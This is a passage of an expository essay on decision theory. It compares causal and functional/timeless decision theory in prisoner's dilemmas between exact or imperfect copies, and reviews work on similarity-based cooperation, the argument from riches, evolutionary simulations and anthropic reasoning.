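The difficulty disappears if the players can find out how similar they are before they move. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues study games in which two principals each choose a policy for an agent that plays for them. Each agent sees a single number that measures, perhaps inaccurately, how different the two policies are, and its policy turns that number into a move.

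In the example, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each principal picks a threshold for its agent. Each agent then sees a number equal to the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. For instance, if the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, they differ by 1/4, so the first agent cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

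If both thresholds are 1, both agents are certain to cooperate. If Alice's principal lowers her threshold to 0.9, Alice defects with probability 0.2, but Bob also sees a larger difference and defects with probability 0.1. Her defections raise her expected payoff by 0.2 and his lower it by 0.3, so it falls from 3 to 2.9. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since Alice already cooperates for certain and Bob would become less likely to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium between the principals.

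A causal decision theorist could accept this reasoning, because changing one policy causes a change in what the other agent observes. But Bob's defections increase half as fast as Alice's, so the other player's cooperation has to be worth at least twice the gain from defecting, in line with the 1/G rule. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and so do pairs of equal thresholds between 0 and 1, where the agents cooperate only some of the time.

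In their main theorem, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, a pair of strategies can arise in equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if it gives each player at least their minimax payoff, the lowest amount to which the opponent can hold them. To construct the equilibrium, we give each agent a policy that plays the intended strategy if the measured difference is low and otherwise holds the other player to their minimax payoff. The measure is 0 if both principals submit these policies and 1 if either submits anything else, so a principal who deviates is held to their minimax payoff.

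One number can therefore support the same outcomes as letting programs read each other's entire code, and the same problem of choosing among those outcomes remains.

Another theorem narrows the choice of equilibrium in symmetric games like the twin dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does. It assumes that the measure treats both players alike, that copies get the lowest readings, and that a high reading gives little information about a policy. Under these conditions, both players receive the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without being worse for the other. The reason is roughly that a principal whose agent received less could do better by submitting a copy of the other agent's policy.

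Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They designed a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions, and a network cooperates more the closer its output is to the cooperating function. The payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Each network receives a noisy measure of the average distance between its outputs and its opponent's.

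In 26 runs, two networks started with random settings and took turns adjusting to each other's current policy. They generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. These networks learned to cooperate when the measured difference was low and to move towards defecting as it rose. After they took turns adjusting to each other, 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by about 0.04 on average.

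The first stage of training taught the networks to cooperate with similar opponents, and their later cooperation depended on this. A network gains nothing from this strategy unless its opponent already uses it, so networks that start at random are unlikely to discover it. The cooperation was also fragile. The pairs cooperated almost fully after the first stage but partly unlearned this once they began adjusting to each other. In one of the 26 successful runs, a player ended with a payoff of about −4.85, barely better than mutual defection.

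## Which recommendation is rational?

When the copy is exact, followers of TDT and CDT can agree that, in the twin dilemma, two followers of TDT will get $1,000,000 each and two followers of CDT will get $1,000 each. They disagree about whether this gives Alice a reason to cooperate.

### The case for defecting

Suppose a friend of Alice's can see into Bob's room and wants her to have as much money as possible. Whichever move Bob makes, the friend will hope she defects and gains $1,000. Alice doesn't need to ask what the friend has seen, because the advice would be the same either way.

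The argument's premises are that defecting is dominant and that Alice has no influence over Bob's move. The payoff table shows that the first is true. The second is also true if influence means causation, since Bob may be too far away for any signal to reach him in time.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts this argument in the case of a prisoner and her clone. They get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz thinks the prisoner should confess, and he calls FDT's advice to stay silent "insane". He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

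The argument doesn't use Bob's payoffs, so it works for any player who has a dominant action. In the skewed dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives Alice 2 and Bob 18, the argument works for Alice but not for Bob.

### The case for cooperating

Defenders of cooperation can make their case most vividly with an example in which the players are programs. Suppose Alice is a deterministic program in a simulated room. Someone runs a copy of her in an identical room and gives both runs the same inputs. As in the twin dilemma, each run can cooperate, which sends $1,000,000 to the other run, or defect, which takes $1,000 for itself.

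Each room also has a screen that the program can write on. Whatever Alice writes on hers, Bob writes on his, so she cannot make the two screens differ. Likewise, whether she presses the button for cooperating or defecting, Bob presses the same one. She can therefore get only $1,000,000 or $1,000, and she gets the larger amount if she cooperates.

One objection is that mutual cooperation is just as impossible as a mismatch if the program in fact returns "defect". Yudkowsky replies, drawing on his argument about impossible worlds, that of the two, Alice can rule out only the mismatch before she has finished deciding.

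Another objection is that Alice has no real choice, because her program and its inputs already determine what she will do. But in a deterministic world, the past determines every choice, including choices that affect only the future. Anyone who thinks people in such a world can still make ordinary choices needs a different reason to deny that Alice can choose to cooperate.

A defender of cooperation can agree that nobody should take a dominated action but dispute which outcomes belong in the table. If she removes the two outcomes in which the copies choose differently, cooperating leads to $1,000,000 and defecting to $1,000. If the friend told Alice what he had seen, Alice would receive an input that Bob had not, and she would no longer be an exact copy of him. A causal theorist will answer that the friend can keep quiet, and that what he would say is still true.

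Real copies are imperfect, but this doesn't favor either theory. Suppose Bob runs Alice's computation with probability m and otherwise chooses independently. Followers of both theories average over the two cases in the same way, and they agree that Alice would do better to defect if Bob chooses independently. Any disagreement about the imperfect copy therefore comes from the case in which he runs her computation.

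The argument's main premise fails when the seats have different payoffs and each copy knows its seat, because the description of the game no longer rules out the copies choosing differently. Alice then needs another reason to expect Bob to choose as she does. She has one if her payoffs are just his multiplied by ten, but not in the skewed dilemma.

### The argument from riches

Critics of CDT have long asked why its followers end up with less money if their choices are rational. In the twin dilemma, pairs who cooperate get a thousand times as much as pairs who follow CDT and defect.

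Causal theorists reply that the cooperators had better options. An agent whose copy cooperates can get $1,000,000 by cooperating or $1,001,000 by defecting, and she takes the smaller amount. An agent whose copy defects can get nothing by cooperating or $1,000 by defecting, and she takes the larger. On this view, an agent benefits from being disposed to cooperate, because her copy shares the disposition, but never from the act of cooperating. Schwarz accepts that clones who stay silent fare better than clones who confess, but he thinks the right question is what one prisoner should do.

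Schwarz prefers to compare how agents do in the same decision problem, however they came to be in it. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one. His own cases involve predictors who occasionally make mistakes, so a follower of CDT will sometimes have the good options. But a follower of CDT never meets an exact copy who cooperates, and a follower of TDT who must pick a single action in the twin dilemma never meets one who defects. A causal theorist can therefore compare what Alice gets only with what she would have got by acting differently, and the two sides already disagree about that.

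In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) traces this kind of disagreement to the design of the experiment. He treats a decision problem like a drug trial, in which the researcher changes one thing, controls for whatever that change doesn't affect, and measures the result. His main example is Newcomb's problem, but one could run the same experiments with copies.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Result in the twin dilemma |
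|---|---|---|
| Alice's act | Everything her act doesn't cause, including Bob's move | Defecting gains her $1,000 |
| Alice's act | Only what her act gives no evidence about | Cooperators get $1,000,000 and defectors $1,000 |
| Alice's decision theory, before the copying | Everything her theory doesn't cause | Theories that recommend cooperating earn $1,000,000 and the others $1,000 |

The first experiment supports CDT and the second supports evidential decision theory. Greene defends the third as a test of rationality. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he finds it odd to think that one could do worse because she is more rational. He also rejects the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards an act it foresees, whatever the agent's reasons. That reply is even weaker in the twin dilemma, where nobody is handing out rewards and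 Bob is simply playing the game.

The third experiment starts when the agent can first adopt a theory. Greene says that if a predictor acted before the agent was born, we would be testing whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. If someone makes Bob by copying Alice after she has adopted a theory, her adopting it causes Bob to have it too. If a factory built the same theory into both of them, nothing Alice has done affected Bob, and the experiment tests the factory's design. Greene's causal standard therefore seems to support cooperation in the first case but not in the second, although the game is the same. TDT recommends cooperating in both.

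The argument from riches is more convincing when neither action is dominant. In Richter's button case, duplicates who push get 10 euros each and duplicates who don't push lose 1,000. A causal theorist can't excuse the loss by saying that not pushing was better whatever the other person did. Greene makes a similar point about the version of Death in Damascus where one city is more pleasant. Nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, but people who follow some theories spend their last day in the worse city.

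In the skewed dilemma, cooperating pairs average 10 and defecting pairs average 4. But Alice gets only 2 when her pair cooperates and 4 when it defects, so a defecting Alice could raise the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection against a cooperating one.

### A case that any theory loses

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes, for any decision theory X, a problem in which a rival outperforms X. Every theory therefore fails a test that the argument from riches might suggest, which is that no rival ever outperforms the correct theory. In the problem, an agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Someone has worked out what X recommends in this problem, and has put $2,000 in the opaque box if X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits taking it. The agent knows all this.

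If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, so followers of a theory that requires taking the transparent box never do worse than followers of X and may do better.

Followers of X can't say they do worse because they have worse options. The contents of the box depend on what X recommends, not on which theory the agent follows, so all agents face the same two boxes. The example suggests that a theory isn't shown to be wrong just because its followers do worse than a rival's in some problem. It doesn't undermine the claim that followers of TDT do better than followers of CDT against exact copies.

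Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories don't face the same problem. An agent who knows which theory she follows can predict her own choice, so her beliefs differ from those of an agent who follows another theory. As Skalse notes, this reply would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. It would rule out the comparison between pairs of copies too, because a follower of TDT can foresee that her copy will cooperate, and a follower of CDT that hers will defect. A defender of TDT who uses this reply to reject the example therefore has to give up the argument from riches.

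One could also reply that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. A follower of TDT reasons similarly about her copy. But Skalse points out that we would hardly say that the person who leaves with $2,000 chose wrongly. The rational choice would then seem to depend on which theory one already follows.

The example has only one player, so it is equally relevant whether or not Alice and Bob have the same payoffs.

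### Decision theories in a simulated population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compared decision theories using a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between randomly paired players. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Some players always defect, as followers of CDT would, some always cooperate, and the rest follow FDT. Before choosing, each player sees a signal of the opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to indicate either of the other two types.

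Only the FDT players use the signal. They assume that another FDT player who sees the same signal will make the same move, and they cooperate only if the signal indicates FDT. If the three types are equally common, their expected payoffs are as follows.

| Opponent | FDT player gets | Defector gets | Cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 3.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperator | 9.85 | 10 | 7 |
| FDT player | 6.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
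| Average | 6.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

FDT players do slightly worse than defectors against the first two types because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. Their whole advantage comes from games against each other.

Topper then simulated 10,000 players over many generations. Players with high payoffs were more likely to reproduce, players with low payoffs were more likely to die, and a few changed type at random. FDT players eventually took over if the signal was at least about 65% accurate. When it was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and spread no faster than the defectors.

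When a player sees an FDT signal, cooperating earns her 3 more than defecting if her opponent follows FDT and has also seen an FDT signal. Otherwise it earns her 3 less. She therefore cooperates only if the probability that her opponent meets both conditions is above 1/2. If the other two types are equally common once the cooperators have died out, this probability is about 0.51 with 65% accuracy and 0.45 with 60%.

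FDT players also took over when they started as a small minority, but only because of the random changes of type. Without those changes, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

The model measures which type spreads, and a type can spread for reasons other than choosing well. If we added impostors who always defect but give off the signals of an FDT player, an impostor could expect 9.4 against an FDT player, compared with the 6.7 that FDT players get from each other. Topper's result therefore depends on types being hard to fake. Players who cooperated whenever the signal indicated their own type, simply because they liked that type, would have done just as well as the FDT players, so the result doesn't depend on the FDT players' reasons for cooperating.

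If each type of agent played as Alice half the time and as Bob half the time, its success would depend on its average payoff. In the skewed dilemma, the average payoffs form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation could spread even though it leaves every Alice with a payoff of 2. This would explain why cooperative agents exist, but it wouldn't give a selfish Alice a reason to cooperate.

### Supposing that a computation returned another answer

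Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no full account of how Alice should suppose that her computation returned an output it can't return. Schwarz explains why this worries him.

Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If Alice's computation in fact returns "defect", then supposing in this way that it returns "cooperate" implies both that Bob cooperates and that he defects. Alice could never rank her actions, because every action would have every consequence.

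The supposition can also make Alice's probabilities incoherent. She has to remain certain of elementary arithmetic to calculate anything, but arithmetic may entail that the computation returns "defect", which she is supposing to be false. She would then be certain of some facts while denying what they entail, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives CDT's formula from simpler conditions on preferences, can be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

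If Alice supposes that her theory gives a different answer to one problem, it is also unclear whether its answers to other problems change. If they do, Schwarz argues, the theory will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

For exact copies in a symmetric game, a defender of TDT has a reasonable answer to most of this. Alice needs to know only one consequence of her supposition, that the computation in the other room returns the same answer, and this follows from the description of the game. Her reasoning is like that of an accountant who works out the tax due on two candidate totals before finishing the addition, even though only one total is mathematically possible. This isn't a general theory of such suppositions, so Schwarz's complaint that FDT lacks one still stands.

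The answer fails when the payoffs depend on the player's seat and the copies' inputs differ. If Alice supposes that the computation returns "cooperate" on her sheet, the description doesn't determine whether its output on Bob's sheet stays fixed. Schwarz's question about other problems now applies to Bob's sheet, and Alice can't choose until she has answered it.

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use a supposition that could be true. Alice might suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this game, as some possible agents are. But she must also decide whether Bob would still be her copy if she were that kind of agent. If he would, he cooperates too. If he stays as he actually is, he may not, so the original disagreement becomes one about whether to suppose that Bob changes with her.

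Some defenders of cooperation argue that the shared computation settles both moves, just as arithmetic settles the answers of two people who correctly work out the same sum, though neither controls the other's answer. They can accept that nothing Alice's body does will affect Bob and still deny that his move is independent of the computation making the choice. But if Alice thinks of herself as the computation, it is no longer obvious whose money she wants, since the computation runs in both rooms. This makes no difference in a symmetric game, where exact copies making the same move receive equal amounts. In the skewed dilemma the amounts can differ, so Alice, as the computation, has no single payoff to pursue selfishly.

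Sharing a computation can also leave an agent worse off. In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore recommends that he have children, while a follower of CDT in his position has none and lives happily. In the twin dilemma, each copy gains from the other's cooperation, but here the son benefits from his father's choice without his own choice benefiting his father. A follower of TDT might avoid the misery, since she reasons from everything she knows, including that she already exists.

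### Caring about the copy

A causal decision theorist will cooperate if she cares enough about her copy. Schwarz points out that staying silent becomes dominant if the prisoner minds her clone's sentence as much as her own. (Strictly, silence is better if the clone stays silent and equally good if the clone confesses, since the two sentences then total ten years either way.) He suggests that evolution could have produced cooperation by giving us such feelings instead of a different decision theory. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others.

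In the twin dilemma, cooperating costs Alice $1,000 and gives Bob $1,000,000 whatever he does, so she should cooperate if she values a dollar for him more than a tenth of a cent for herself. She would have to care more about him in the skewed dilemma. If Bob cooperates, Alice loses 10 by cooperating and he gains 18, so she must value his payoff at more than 5/9 of her own. That is also enough to make cooperating better if he defects. She will still end up with only 2 for herself.

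This explains how followers of CDT could come to cooperate, but the original question was what a selfish agent should do.

### Committing before the copying

Suppose a selfish follower of CDT learns in the morning that someone will copy her at noon and that the two copies will then play the twin dilemma. As Soares and Fallenstein showed for a similar game, she should program herself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. She should be willing to pay nearly $999,000 to be able to do this.

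A commitment she made in the afternoon would have no effect on Bob, so CDT would recommend against it. Even in the morning, she has a causal reason to become someone who cooperates with copies made after the change, but not with copies that already exist. If she expected to play against an older copy too, she would program herself to defect against it, even if she were sure it was making the same change for the same reasons.

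Several philosophers have proposed theories that keep the benefits of commitment without this restriction. Greene reviews three of them:

- David Gauthier's agents carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Against a copy, the result depends on which earlier time we choose. Cooperating was the better plan before the copying, but not after it.
- Edward McClennen's "resolute" agents carry out plans that they actually resolved to follow. They cooperate if someone warns them about the game before the copying, and otherwise choose as CDT recommends.
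- Christopher Meacham's agents act as they would have bound themselves to act, judging by the beliefs they had before any evidence. They need no warning. But if the theory uses causal expected payoffs, they must know how likely it was, on those beliefs, that the copying still lay ahead. Greene doubts that such a probability exists.

Even when committing to an act is the best choice, the act itself may not be rational. If someone offered Alice a million dollars to become bad at arithmetic, she might be wise to accept, but her sums would still be wrong. A defender of cooperation can reply that Alice's reward depends on how she thinks, whereas the payoffs in the twin dilemma depend only on what the players do. Greene excludes rewards like Alice's from his experiments for a similar reason.

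This route to cooperation can fail if the payoffs depend on the seat. An agent who expects to be Alice or Bob with equal probability would commit to cooperating in both seats of the skewed dilemma. But suppose she cares only about the original, and knows that the original will be Alice and the copy will be Bob. Her best program is then "defect as Alice, cooperate as Bob", which gives Alice 12 and Bob nothing. The same thing could happen in the twin dilemma if the sheets identified the original. She would program the original to defect and the copy to cooperate, and collect $1,001,000.

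### Doubt about which copy one is

Another proposal changes the agent's beliefs about where she is, rather than her values. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have simulated the agent to predict her choice, and she can't tell whether she is real or the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with the case in which she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is real, taking only that box costs her $1,000. CDT then favours taking one box by (1/2 × $1,000,000) − (1/2 × $1,000) = $499,500.

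The calculation assumes that the simulation wants the real agent to be rich. If the simulation instead cares only about itself and expects the predictor to switch it off, it gains nothing from its choice, and the agent should take both boxes.

Two selfish players are in an even worse position. If Alice doesn't know whether she is Alice or Bob, cooperating costs her $1,000 either way, and the $1,000,000 it produces always goes to the other player.

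| What the agent might be | What she wants | Gain from taking one box or cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| The real agent or a simulation | Money for the real agent, in both cases | $499,500 |
| The real agent or a simulation | Money for the real agent if she is real, nothing if she is not | −$500 |
| Alice or Bob | Money for whichever of them she is | −$1,000 |

Alice's doubt about whether she is a simulation supports cooperating only if she would care about the same payoff either way. Cooper and colleagues meet this condition in prisoner's dilemmas by having the agent treat the other player's move as the result of simulations of her. Alice then thinks she may be one of the simulations that determine Bob's move, but she wants the real Alice to get the money in either case. If she assigns a probability of 1/2 to being a simulation, cooperating is again worth $499,500 more than defecting.

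That figure is half of $999,000, the slope of V(q) in the twin dilemma. A follower of TDT adds together the effects of Alice's move and Bob's move on Alice's payoff. A causal theorist with these doubts gives each of those effects a probability of one half, because she is never certain whether she is making Alice's move or Bob's.

To see how far the method extends, Cooper and colleagues let the other player's chance of cooperating depend on the agent's in almost any way. They begin with cases where a fixed number of simulations could reproduce this dependence. Each simulation independently picks an action using the agent's own probabilities, and the other player responds to the results. The agent's credence that she is in a given position is proportional to the number of times she expects to occupy it. They prove that in these cases CDT permits a set of probabilities exactly when no small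 shift towards any one action would raise the agent's expected payoff, as judged before the game. The set with the highest expected payoff always meets this condition.

Others can pass it too, as their example of two twins shows. Mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 2, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Theodora has to choose on two separate awakenings, without remembering the first, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability

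1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can reproduce this by imagining that Theodora simulates her three times on each awakening. Theodora then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. There are six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. CDT permits three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff before the game |
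|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the second is the worst. The method permits Dorothea to choose the best policy but doesn't require her to. This problem doesn't arise in the twin dilemma with independent coins. There, the slope of V(q) is positive everywhere, so only cooperating with certainty passes the test.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to some relationships that no fixed number of simulations can reproduce. Suitable beliefs about the agent's position still make the best policy permissible if the other player's probabilities change smoothly with the agent's, but if they can jump suddenly, sometimes no reasonable beliefs do. The general result also requires the actions to be independent once the policies are fixed, so it doesn't guarantee this for copies whose coins always agree.

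The theorem uses only Alice's payoffs, so Bob's can be different. It also needs a function that gives Bob's probabilities for each choice Alice could make. In a symmetric game against an exact copy, Bob's probabilities equal Alice's, but nothing in the skewed dilemma determines this function. Alice's sheet also tells her that she is Alice, so she can still doubt her position only if she thinks that Bob's reasoning contains a simulation of her reading the same sheet.
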